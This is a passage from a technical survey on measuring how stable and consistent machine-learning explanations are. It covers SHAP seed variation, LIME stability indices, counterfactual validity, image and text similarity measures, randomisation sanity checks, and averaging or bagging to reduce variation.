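| Hyperparameter sensitivity | The explainer's settings | 6 |

The last column counts the papers that proposed each measure or a variant of it, not how often people use the measure. For comparison, 75 papers proposed tests of faithfulness that change parts of the input according to the explanation. Only setup consistency and hyperparameter sensitivity measure consistency, and the review found no paper that proposed either for explanations written in words.

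No group of measures deals specifically with retraining the explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues say that setup consistency needs testing only if the explanation method is non-deterministic. Someone who followed this advice might skip this test for a trained CounteRGAN because it takes no random noise, even though retraining it could change all its explanations.

### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure neighbour stability with a ratio. With e(x) for the explanation of input x, written as a list of numbers, and x̃ for a similar input, it is

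L(x) = max over x̃ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

This measure is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If the input changes by 0.1 and the explanation by 0.5, the ratio is 5. The measure takes the highest ratio among nearby inputs, so a single input can make it high even if the explanation barely changes for all the others.

The search for the worst neighbour requires a new explanation at every step. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 steps for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For categorical data, where tiny changes make little sense, they compared real records that were close together.

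Most of the explainers tested were unstable. In one example, an image classifier recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 in the original photograph and 0.7307 in a slightly altered copy. The two photographs looked almost the same, but the maps of important pixels were very different.

The explainer's own noise can distort any test of similar inputs, and this ratio magnifies the noise when the inputs are very close. Suppose two runs on the same input give explanations that differ by 0.02. This noise alone produces a ratio of 0.2 if the neighbour is 0.1 away, and 20 if it is 0.001 away. A search for the highest ratio will therefore tend to pick neighbours almost identical to x, and its result will mostly reflect the noise. This may explain some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in LIME.

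Using the same noise for both inputs would help. DISSECT doesn't have this problem because its generator is deterministic. However, its noise test doesn't divide by the distance between the inputs, so its scores depend on how much the testers altered the images.

The model being explained can also cause a high ratio. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio is at most G/(2σ) for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Here G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of noise. Explanations can therefore be less stable when the model is steeper. Doubling σ halves the limit without changing the model, and with enough noise SmoothGrad would give nearly every input the same explanation.

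Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explainer should be stable when the model isn't depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see everything that affected the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next, but someone trying to understand the subject the model deals with needs the factors the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore name no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare explainers.

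Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change whenever the model's behaviour does, even if the decision stays the same. They also want to compare explainers whose scores have different scales, so they use percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max over x̃ of ‖(e(x) − e(x̃)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x̃) / x‖

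The divisions inside the bars apply to each number separately, and the model must make the same decision for x̃ as for x. Two other versions have different denominators. Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the model's internal activations, and relative output stability uses the change in its logits. Despite the names, a high value on any of these measures means the explanation is unstable.

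Suppose a 1% change in the input changes the explanation by 50%. The relative input stability is 50, which suggests that the explanation is unstable. If the model's activations also changed by 50%, the relative representation stability is only 1, and the change in the explanation may be justified. Relative representation stability therefore improves on relative input stability, but an unjustified change in the explanation can still get a good score, because activations can change in ways that don't affect the decision.

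Percentage change exaggerates small differences when a score is close to zero. A feature whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, while one that goes from 0.40 to 0.36 has changed by 10%, so the unimportant feature dominates the result. For a counterfactual, most features or pixels don't change, so the formula would divide by zero. Dividing by the total size of the change would be safer.

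Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a control that assigned importance at random. They used three datasets, with 100 inputs from each and 50 slightly altered copies of every input. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the two new versions of the measure, by an average of 12.7%. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, so its stability is expected and doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful.

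Testers also make larger changes to the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study that tested SHAP by shuffling values, inserting medians and adding random noise. Replacing an applicant's income with the median can change the model's decision, in which case a different explanation doesn't indicate instability.

### Repeated runs

To measure repeat-run consistency, a tester keeps the input fixed and compares explanations from several runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) introduced two indices for this. LIME generates random points, gets a prediction for each from the model being explained, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to points near the input. The explanation consists of the p most important features and their coefficients. Because each run uses different random points,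 the selected features and their coefficients can change between runs.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares which features LIME selects. If F_a and F_b are the sets from two runs,

VSI = average over all pairs of runs of |F_a ∩ F_b| / p

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether a feature's coefficients from different runs are statistically equal, using a probability distribution that Visani and colleagues derive for the coefficients. It complements the index that measures whether LIME selects the same features, because LIME could select income in every run but give it a very different weight each time.

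A high VSI can be mostly due to chance. Two random selections of p features out of P have an expected VSI of p/P, which is 19% for three features out of 16 but 75% for three out of four. The CSI can make poor estimates look consistent, because if each run uses few points, the coefficients are so uncertain that a statistical test will rarely find a difference between runs. Neither index measures whether the linear model fits the model it explains. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the most stable explanation among those that fit well enough.

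Other measures work for any explainer that scores features. The Euclidean distance between two lists of scores e and e′ is

d(e, e′) = √( Σ_m (e_m − e′_m)² )

It takes in every score but doesn't directly measure whether the ranking has changed. The top-k Jaccard distance uses only the sets A and B of the k highest-ranked features:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two top-3 lists share two features, they contain four different features together, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For top-3 lists, the only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Alice's two lists from the first section share no features, so their distance is 1. The Jaccard distance ignores the order within the top three and all features ranked below them.

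Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes in the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. For each depth ℓ, let A_ℓ be the share of the first ℓ features that two rankings have in common. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use for SHAP, the distance for d features is

1 − RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_{ℓ=1}^{d} p^{ℓ−1} · (1 − A_ℓ), with p = 1 − 1/d

Here p only sets how quickly the weights fall. The three measures can disagree completely. Suppose the scores in one run are 0.101 for savings, 0.100 for income, 0.051 for credit history and 0.050 for loan length. The table shows three ways a second run could differ.

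| Second run | Euclidean distance | Top-3 Jaccard distance | 1 − RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and income swap scores | 0.001 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Credit history and loan length swap scores | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The score for savings rises to 0.201 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The Euclidean distance is largest in the last row, where the ranking is unchanged. The Jaccard distance reacts only when a feature leaves the top three, even if its score has changed by just 0.001. Only RBO reacts strongly when the main reason changes.

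### The two seeds in the SHAP study

Hwang and colleagues used these distances to separate two causes of variation in SHAP. A model seed controls how the classifier is trained. An explainer seed controls which 100 training records SHAP uses to fill in the features it removes. They varied each seed over five runs while holding the other fixed, which gives ten pairs of explanations per person. They repeated this on four datasets with five types of model, ranging from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

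| Dataset | Records | Features | Seed that usually causes more disagreement | Pairs with different top-3 lists (FT-Transformer, explainer seed varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Model | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Model | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |

The model seed probably matters more with small datasets because a classifier trained on little data varies more between training runs, though some types of model are exceptions. Explanations of retrained models can also legitimately disagree, since two classifiers may produce the same decision in different ways, whereas changing the explainer seed does not change the classifier.

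SHAP removes combinations of features, and when there were too many to try them all, the software ignored the explainer seed in choosing which ones to use. This should mainly affect German Credit, which has the most features. Hwang and colleagues also didn't test every combination of the two seeds, so their results can't show whether some trained models are much more sensitive than others to the explainer seed.

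On Give Me Some Credit, even the most important feature was unstable. With the FT-Transformer, it differed in 42.9% of pairs and changed at least once in five runs for 67.7% of people. On German Credit, it differed in only 4.4% of pairs. CTE, an improved way of choosing the 100 records, reduced the share of differing pairs on Give Me Some Credit to 32.0%. In the same setting, using 1,600 random records instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 lists from 49% to 19%.

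### Comparing disagreement with chance

A distance of 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few of the measures they reviewed have a clear threshold. Hwang and colleagues therefore compare their results with two models of random variation.

For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and changes it at random. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^s, where s is the number of feature pairs whose order differs from the central ranking. With q = 0.4, a ranking with one reversed pair is 40% as likely as the central one. They simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings for each q value (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), calculated the average distance for each, and used the lowest average as the threshold.

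For Euclidean distances they use the Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total T among the features at random. The average squared distance between two such divisions is

𝔼‖X − Y‖² = (2T² / (κ + 1)) · ( 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r) )

Here r is the number of important features, ρ is their expected share of the total, and a higher κ means less random variation. They set T to 0.4, treated a third of the features as important, and tried several values of ρ and κ. The threshold is the square root of the lowest result.

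Under random sampling, the share of pairs above the Euclidean threshold rounds to 0% on every dataset, although up to 49% exceed the Jaccard threshold. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the Euclidean distance gives an illusion of stability. They explain that many features have nearly equal scores, so a small change can reorder them, as in the example with savings and income.

This is right about the measures, but the thresholds exaggerate the contrast. With ten features, the Euclidean threshold is about 0.125. If the absolute values of a person's SHAP scores add up to only 0.05 in each run, the lists from two runs can't be more than 0.1 apart, so they fall below the threshold even if they have nothing in common. A reference total matched to each person would be fairer.

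The Jaccard threshold errs in the other direction. It is 0.298 for German Credit, but the smallest possible nonzero distance is 0.5, so any change in the top three exceeds it. The Mallows formula implies that two rankings with q = 0.3, the mildest random reference, would have different top-3 lists about 57% of the time. SHAP's rate on German Credit is lower, at 28%. That may still be too high for a loan applicant, but the comparison with chance doesn't show that.

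Hwang and colleagues also calculate a better score for individuals, the probability that five random rankings from the Mallows model would disagree at least as much, on average, as the person's five explanations did. It is 0.002 for Alice and 0.68 for the median applicant in German Credit. Alice is a real record in that dataset, but a very unusual one, since most applicants get much more consistent explanations.

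Her case also shows that a confident prediction can have unstable explanations. The classifier gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, yet her top-3 list differed in all ten pairs of runs. In general, explanations varied more for uncertain predictions (40% to 60%) than for confident ones (at most 10% or at least 90%). On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, explanations for several types of model varied more for the confident predictions.

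SHAP's scores add up to the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, only 6.7% of people fall seriously behind on their debts. If the average prediction is about 7% and the classifier gives someone a 3% risk, that person's scores add up to −0.04. Often the scores will all be small, and random noise can easily change their order. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small scores explain these changes in order, but they didn't test whether the scores are small because bad debts are rare.

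Low variation can also be misleading. If SHAP uses 100 cluster centres found by k-means instead of 100 random records, its explanations hardly change between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with random records. SHAP was consistently measuring feature contributions against the cluster centres, which describe a slightly different population from the real one.

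### Applying the two-seed design to a generator

SHAP has no generator to train, so extending this design to generative explainers is an inference that Hwang and colleagues didn't test. A generative explainer involves three seeds, one each for training the explained model, training the generator, and sampling. To test the generator's stability, a tester would keep the explained model fixed, train five generators with different seeds, and run each one five times on every input. The 25 explanations for each input form 50 pairs from the same generator and 250 pairs from different generators, enough to estimate both parts of the variance decomposition in the first section. Testing a single generator wouldn't be enough, because a collapsed generator produces the same explanation on every run.

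Fixing the sampling seed while varying the training seed works less well for generative models than for SHAP. With a fixed explainer seed, SHAP uses the same 100 records for each retrained classifier. A fixed sampling seed gives each generator the same noise vector, but one generator may turn it into darker hair and another into a beard, because training doesn't fix what each latent coordinate represents. It is better to draw new noise for every run and average over many pairs.

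The random reference also needs replacing, because a generated image isn't a ranking. One option is to compare the variation for a single person with the variation between people:

R = (average distance between two explanations of the same input) / (average distance between explanations of different inputs)

If R is close to 1, Alice's explanations differ from each other about as much as from those of other applicants, so they contain little information about her. If both averages are close to zero, the explainer gives everyone nearly the same explanation. This may be due to mode collapse, or the explained model may treat everyone alike. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a related measure, which counts how many pairs of inputs get different explanations, but they found only two papers that proposed such a measure.

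### Old counterfactuals and retrained classifiers

The usual measure of robustness to model changes, which the first section introduced, is the share of retrained models f₁, …, f_M that give the old counterfactual x′ the desired result y:

validity = (1/M) · (number of models with f_j(x′) = y)

The applicant in the first section had a counterfactual income of £55,000. If the bank retrains its model five times and the new versions require £53,000, £54,000, £55,000, £56,000 and £57,000, the counterfactual works for three of the five, so its validity is 60%. A counterfactual of £57,000 would have had a validity of 100%, but the applicant would have needed £7,000 more income instead of £5,000. High validity can therefore mean that the change is larger than necessary, so testers should also report the size of the change.

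An old counterfactual can stay valid after retraining even when a new search would recommend different changes. To measure retraining consistency, a tester therefore has to generate a new counterfactual for each retrained model and compare the changes, for example with the Jaccard distance between the sets of changed features. Low agreement isn't necessarily caused by the explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues leave agreement across models out of their definition of consistency because different models can make the same prediction for different reasons.

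### Images

The simplest way to compare two counterfactual images a and b is to average the squared differences between their n pixels:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ_i (a_i − b_i)²

Mean squared error (MSE) weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters to a viewer. Suppose an image has 40,000 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. Adding glasses changes 1,000 of them by 0.5, which gives an MSE of 0.006. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives a higher MSE, 0.010, although most people would consider the glasses the more important change.

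The structural similarity index (SSIM), which several papers in Dembinsky and colleagues' review use for maps of important pixels, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows:

SSIM = [ (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) ] / [ (μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂) ]

In each window, μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and σ_ab is the covariance, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The index is 1 for identical windows, and the final score is the average over all windows. The score is less sensitive to an even change in brightness. But if two counterfactuals leave 95% of the windows untouched, the score will be at least about 0.95 for almost any changes in the rest, so it will be high even if one image adds a beard and the other adds glasses.

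LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the section on diffusion, has roughly this form:

distance = Σ_l w_l · ‖φ_l(a) − φ_l(b)‖²

Here φ_l is a neural network's representation of an image at layer l, and w_l is that layer's weight. In practice the formula also averages over image positions. LPIPS matches human judgements more closely than pixel differences do, but as with DiME, it also counts changes in the background.

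Dividing by the size of the changes would make these distances easier to interpret. With δ_a and δ_b for the changes from the original photograph, one could use

‖δ_a − δ_b‖² / ( ‖δ_a‖² + ‖δ_b‖² )

This measure is 0 if the changes are the same, 1 if they affect entirely different pixels, and 2 if they are exact opposites. It would detect the difference between the beard and the glasses even if most of the image stayed the same.

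Comparing attributes comes closer to what users want to know. The diversity score used for SCE and the methods compared with it, described in the section on diffusion, is one minus the cosine similarity between two lists of attribute changes. The cosine similarity therefore measures agreement. If one counterfactual only darkens the hair and the other only adds a beard, the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agreement is 0.

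A shared side effect can hide this disagreement. Suppose both counterfactuals also make the person look older, by 2 on the same scale. The changes are now (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their cosine similarity rises to 4/5 = 0.8. Such side effects are common in an entangled latent space, so an explainer might get a higher consistency score because its latent space is more entangled. Before computing the score, a tester should check which attributes affect the explained model, for instance by changing them one at a time, and leave out those that don't. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the changes and any change in attributes that aren't on the list.

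### Texts

Many papers use scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, to compare written explanations. These scores are poor measures of whether two explanations agree. For example, "Her savings are too low" shares few words with "She has put too little money aside", which means the same thing, but nearly all its words with "Her savings are not too low", which contradicts it.

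Embedding similarity uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, and then calculates the cosine between the vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Comparing embeddings usually matches a sentence about putting money aside with one about savings. But embeddings partly reflect the topic, so two explanations of why Alice was refused a loan will have fairly similar embeddings even if one cites her savings and the other her credit history. A tester could use explanations for other applicants to measure how similar two texts are when they share only the topic.

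Entailment is stricter. A language model judges whether one text follows from another, and two explanations count as having the same meaning if each follows from the other:

a ~ b if P(a implies b) > t and P(b implies a) > t

where t is a threshold such as 0.5. This rule separates low savings from a short credit history, and it handles "not". It can be too strict, however. "Her savings are low" follows from "Her savings are low and her credit history is short", but not the other way round, so the two count as different although they share a reason. The groups may also be inconsistent, because the model might judge that a matches b and b matches c, but that a doesn't match c.

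Once a tester has sorted the explanations into groups by meaning, the natural measure of consistency is the share of pairs in the same group. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use such a measure to test how consistently language models translate software requirements into logical formulas. With n texts, of which n_k are in group k,

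C = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

If three of five explanations give Alice's savings as the reason and two give her credit history, C is (3 · 2 + 2 · 1)/(5 · 4) = 0.4. Of the ten possible pairs, three match on savings and one matches on credit history.

The expected value of C doesn't depend on the number of runs. This is an advantage over the stricter measure in Atil and colleagues' tests, which required all ten runs to agree. If a model gives one reason 90% of the time and another 10%, two runs agree 82% of the time, but all ten agree only about 35% of the time. A hundred runs would almost never all agree, although the model would be just as consistent.

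Five runs still give only a rough estimate. C can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, and a model that is equally likely to give either of two reasons will give the same one in all five runs in about 6% of tests. Like every measure of agreement between runs, C also gives a perfect score to a model that repeats a stock answer.

The result also depends on who or what sorts the texts. Newcomb and Ochoa worked with logical formulas, so they could use strict rules to decide whether two were equivalent. A lenient judge might put all five of Alice's explanations in one group, "weak finances", and C would be 1. A strict judge might separate one of the three texts about savings from the other two because it mentions that she withdrew money recently. The groups would then contain two, one and two texts, and C would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

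## Removing variation or reporting it

Any score that rewards only agreement can be perfect for an explainer that explains nothing. For example, an explainer that tells every rejected applicant that their savings are too low, without using the application or the classifier, gives the same answer across runs, training seeds and similar inputs.

At least one published explainer comes close to this. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) present LAPACE, a method with a variant that gives every rejected applicant the same few profiles of typical accepted applicants. They correctly describe this variant as perfectly robust to small changes in the input, but its output would also stay the same if the bank swapped one rejected applicant for another.

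Comparing the explanations given to very different applicants immediately exposes an explainer that always gives the same explanation. A faithfulness test does too, because changing the feature named in the explanation often won't change the decision. *XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both stability and faithfulness for models that predict a person's age from brain scans. Its confirmation score measures how often claims about a model reappear on held-out data, and its faithfulness score measures how often changing a feature moves the prediction in the claimed direction. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 1.00 for confirmation but only 0.13 for faithfulness. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, scored 1.00 and 0.94. A stability test alone would have rated the two sets of explanations equally good. Part of the gap may come from the faithfulness test,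 though, because a decision tree's output changes in steps and a small change to a feature often has no effect.

### Randomising the explained model

A third test changes the model being explained and checks whether the explanations change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the top, until every layer was random. At each stage, they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

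For example, the gradient of the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation that consists of the gradient must change when the weights do. If an explanation map stays the same after every weight is randomized, it can't reflect anything the network learned.

Another experiment trained a new network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of them. The network could only memorise the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network as for the properly trained one doesn't explain how the images relate to their labels.

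Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights larger regions, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. The maps from both methods hardly changed however many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

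For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with those of the original map also showed that they were similar. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

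The outcome of the randomisation check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients then passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another. Researchers still use the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed a lot after randomisation. Passing proves little by itself, because an explainer that converted the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass easily.

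The randomisation check needs adapting for generative explainers. A trained CounteRGAN produces counterfactuals without using the classifier, so randomising the classifier would not change them. The tester would have to train a new generator against the randomised classifier. Since retraining itself changes explanations, the tester would also need generators trained with new seeds against the original classifier for comparison. If the explanations changed no more with the random classifier than with a new seed, they would carry little information about the classifier. Training the classifier on shuffled labels may work better than randomising its weights, because a network with random weights might assign every image to the same class, and then no counterfactual could change its decision.

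In recent work cited by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, random baselines also matched fully trained sparse autoencoders on two common kinds of test. One looks for concepts in the autoencoder's features, and the other edits the model's behaviour through them. Good results on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has learned the model's real features.

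### The case for a single explanation

Passing these tests doesn't settle how many explanations a person should get. One stable explanation has practical advantages. Alice might spend two years building up her savings because the bank told her to. If she contests the decision and shows that her savings were higher than the bank thought, the bank shouldn't be able to rerun the software and cite her credit history instead.

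Variation also lets a provider pick the explanation it likes best. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, describe a statistician who finds no effect in a drug trial, reruns the analysis with a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. They call this a form of p-hacking, the practice of repeating analyses until one gives the desired answer.

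A bank could also rerun an explainer until it gets an explanation it prefers. Suppose 90% of the explainer's counterfactuals for a rejected woman mention her gender. The bank has a 41% chance of getting at least one that doesn't in five runs, and an 88% chance in 20 runs. A fixed seed prevents this only if the bank can't choose the seed, for example because a published rule derives it from the application number.

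### The case for several explanations

A single counterfactual, however stable, hides the other changes that would have worked. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, therefore searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ_i loss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ_i dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

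The first two terms push each counterfactual towards the desired decision and keep it close to the original. The determinant rewards differences between the counterfactuals. For two of them at a distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. There is therefore little to gain from making two counterfactuals extremely different.

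Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. They compared it with a method that restarts an ordinary search from random points, much like rerunning an explainer with new seeds. On COMPAS, the dataset of arrests, most of the ten results from that method were duplicates or failed to change the decision. The tradeoff for DiCE's variety is that its counterfactuals are further from the original.

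One of their examples is an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 45 hours a week. The classifier predicts an income of at most $50,000 for her. In one of the four counterfactuals, she has a professional degree, works 57 hours a week and is married. In another, she is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The second is useless as advice but might interest someone checking the classifier for bias.

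Mothilal and colleagues simulated a user to estimate how much such a set would help. They assumed the user would expect a new case to get the same decision as the closest known example, either the original or one of the counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, the simulated user predicted the classifier's decisions on nearby cases about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. They call this a best case and present their measures as preparation for experiments with people, not as a replacement. A real applicant might read only the first counterfactual or combine two of them wrongly.

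*Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) says that a set of counterfactuals shows users several routes to the outcome they want, "provided they are understood properly". It proposes that a language model explain the set, but this could bring back the variation from token sampling. The set can also vary, because DiCE, which generates it, starts from random points and may return four different counterfactuals on another run.

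DiVE applies a similar idea to images. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, search a VAE's latent space for several changes ε₁, …, ε_n at once and add a penalty for similar directions:

L_div = √( Σ_{i≠j} cos(ε_i, ε_j)² )

The penalty is zero when all the changes are at right angles. But several latent coordinates may affect a smile, so changes at right angles can still all produce wider smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues call such explanations of a smile classifier trivial because they tell a developer nothing new. Their method therefore measures how strongly each coordinate influences the classifier, groups the coordinates that act together, and lets each explanation change only one group. Another version keeps the most influential coordinates fixed, so the search has to find less obvious causes, such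 as hair colour.

This helps someone looking for hidden biases, but someone who wants to know the main reason for a decision could miss it if the explainer holds that reason fixed. The groups also depend on the latent space, and therefore on the VAE's training seed.

### Averages, votes and bagging

Fixed seeds, deterministic sampling and batch-invariant kernels make reruns identical, but they do it by keeping one arbitrary result. Averaging tries to cancel the randomness. If someone trains M explainers and runs each one R times, the variance of the average is

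between/M + within/(M · R)

In one example from the first section, the variance was 0.16 between explainers and 0.09 between runs of the same explainer. Averaging 25 runs of a single explainer leaves a variance of 0.164, nearly all of it from that explainer's training seed. Averaging five runs from each of five explainers also uses 25 runs but lowers the variance to 0.036. Averaging reruns takes little compute, but here it removes only the smaller part of the variation.

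The average of several valid counterfactuals may not be valid. Suppose the classifier would accept Alice if she had either £4,000 more in savings or two more years of credit history. The average of the two gives her £2,000 more and one more year, and the classifier still rejects her. This can't happen with a linear classifier, because all accepted applications lie on one side of a flat boundary and any average of them does too. With images, the average of a dark-haired face and a bearded one may also not look like a real face.

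Averaging makes more sense for importance scores than for counterfactuals, because the scores don't have to describe a possible applicant. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) derives such scores from DiCE's counterfactuals. The scores stayed almost the same when the weight on diversity changed, with correlations above 0.96 on all four datasets. But Alice can't learn from an average score that either change would be enough by itself.

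A majority vote returns one of the generated explanations, so the result is valid if that explanation was. If an explainer gives Alice's savings as the reason in 60% of runs and her credit history in 40%, a majority vote selects her savings 68% of the time over five runs and 85% of the time over 25. With enough runs the result hardly ever changes, but Alice isn't told about the reason given in 40% of them.

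Bagging averages whole models. In the version that Williams and Schuler use, a program trains V models with different seeds, each on a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. They call a method stable if two seeds give predictions at least ε apart with a probability of no more than δ. For predictions between 0 and 1 on k test cases, enough models are

V ≥ ( log(2k/δ) / ε² ) · ( 4v² + 2ε/3 )

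where v² is the largest variance of a single model's prediction. With one test case, ε and δ both at 0.1 and the highest possible variance, 1/4, the formula gives 320 models. In a simulation with 1,000 seeds, predictions from two single neural networks differed by more than 0.1 in 75% of pairs, while none of the pairs of bagged networks did.

Their second simulation estimated the effect of a treatment and showed that simple averaging can fail. With the data split into two parts, 90.5% of pairs of estimates differed by more than 0.01. After averaging over 80 seeds, the share was still about 90%. Averaging 80 independent estimates normally makes the spread about nine times smaller, so a few extreme estimates may have dominated the averages. Averaging worked when each prediction came from models trained on all the other cases, but it took ten minutes. An adaptive form of bagging, which adds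 models until the estimate is stable enough, took 20 seconds and came very close to its target of 1%.

Williams and Schuler tested predictions and effect estimates, not explanations. Their formula could in principle cover an importance score between 0 and 1, but a counterfactual search can jump between answers after a tiny change. If the search minimizes a penalty that is 1.00 for darker hair and 1.01 for a beard, a slight shift in the classifier's predictions can reverse the choice. Bagging the classifier would make such shifts smaller but would not rule out a jump. The bank would also have to make its decisions with the bagged classifier, or the explanations would describe a different model.

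### Accepting only what several seeds support

A researcher can discard explanations that don't reappear, rather than average them all. Qiao and colleagues trained their model with five seeds and kept only the claims about it that passed thresholds for both reproducibility and faithfulness. A claim's reproducibility was the lowest of three scores: how consistently it reappeared, how many runs they could assess it in, and how closely the runs agreed. They then tested the claims on new people and separately trained models.

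| How they selected the claims | Claims | Confirmation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single run | 33 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| From several runs combined | 32 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Combined, then filtered | 29 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Combining runs accounts for most of the improvement in confirmation. The filter's effect is less certain because XAI-REFINE also retrains the model to agree better with published research. The final model's scores are identical to those in the last row, so if the other two rows describe the original model, some of the gain comes from the retraining.

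A rule like this keeps whatever training produces often, whether or not it is true. If a claim must appear in at least four of five runs, a real pattern that each run has a 20% chance of finding has less than a 1% chance of passing, while an artefact that appears in 90% of runs has a 92% chance. The rare features of sparse autoencoders would often fail such a test. Qiao and colleagues warn that a stable explanation may describe a stable shortcut, so they also require faithfulness.

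### Fixing the destination or the vocabulary

LAPACE makes explanations stable by fixing where they end. Its VAE arranges the latent space in clusters, with five for each class in the main experiments. To explain a rejection, it encodes the application as z_x and moves in a straight line towards the centre z_c of each cluster of accepted applicants:

z_τ = (1 − τ) · z_x + τ · z_c, with τ rising from 0 to 1

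Decoding these points gives a series of profiles that increasingly resemble typical accepted applicants. LAPACE-First returns the first profile on each path that the classifier accepts. LAPACE-Last, the variant with the constant output, returns the last profile on the path.

Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE-Last on four datasets with two classifiers each. Every counterfactual still got the desired decision when they retrained the classifier on other selections of the data. The method is also very fast once the VAE is trained. But its counterfactuals involve larger changes than those from explainers that look for the nearest accepted case. Alice would learn how she differs from a typical successful applicant, but not the smallest change that would have been enough in her case. LAPACE-First is better for finding that change, but its result depends on her exact application, so it lacks the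 guarantee.

The fixed profiles come from one training run of the VAE. Another seed might move the cluster centres, which would change the advice for every user. Jiang and colleagues cite the low variation across repeated runs as evidence of stability, but those runs used different groups of 100 test cases. LAPACE shows users a path to each of the five centres, so they see several options, although the number of clusters is also a choice.

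Madsen and colleagues fix the vocabulary of the explanations. Their company, Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B together with a list of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a label and a description. Before the model's last step, a special layer splits the score ℓ_y of each possible output token y into contributions from the concepts:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

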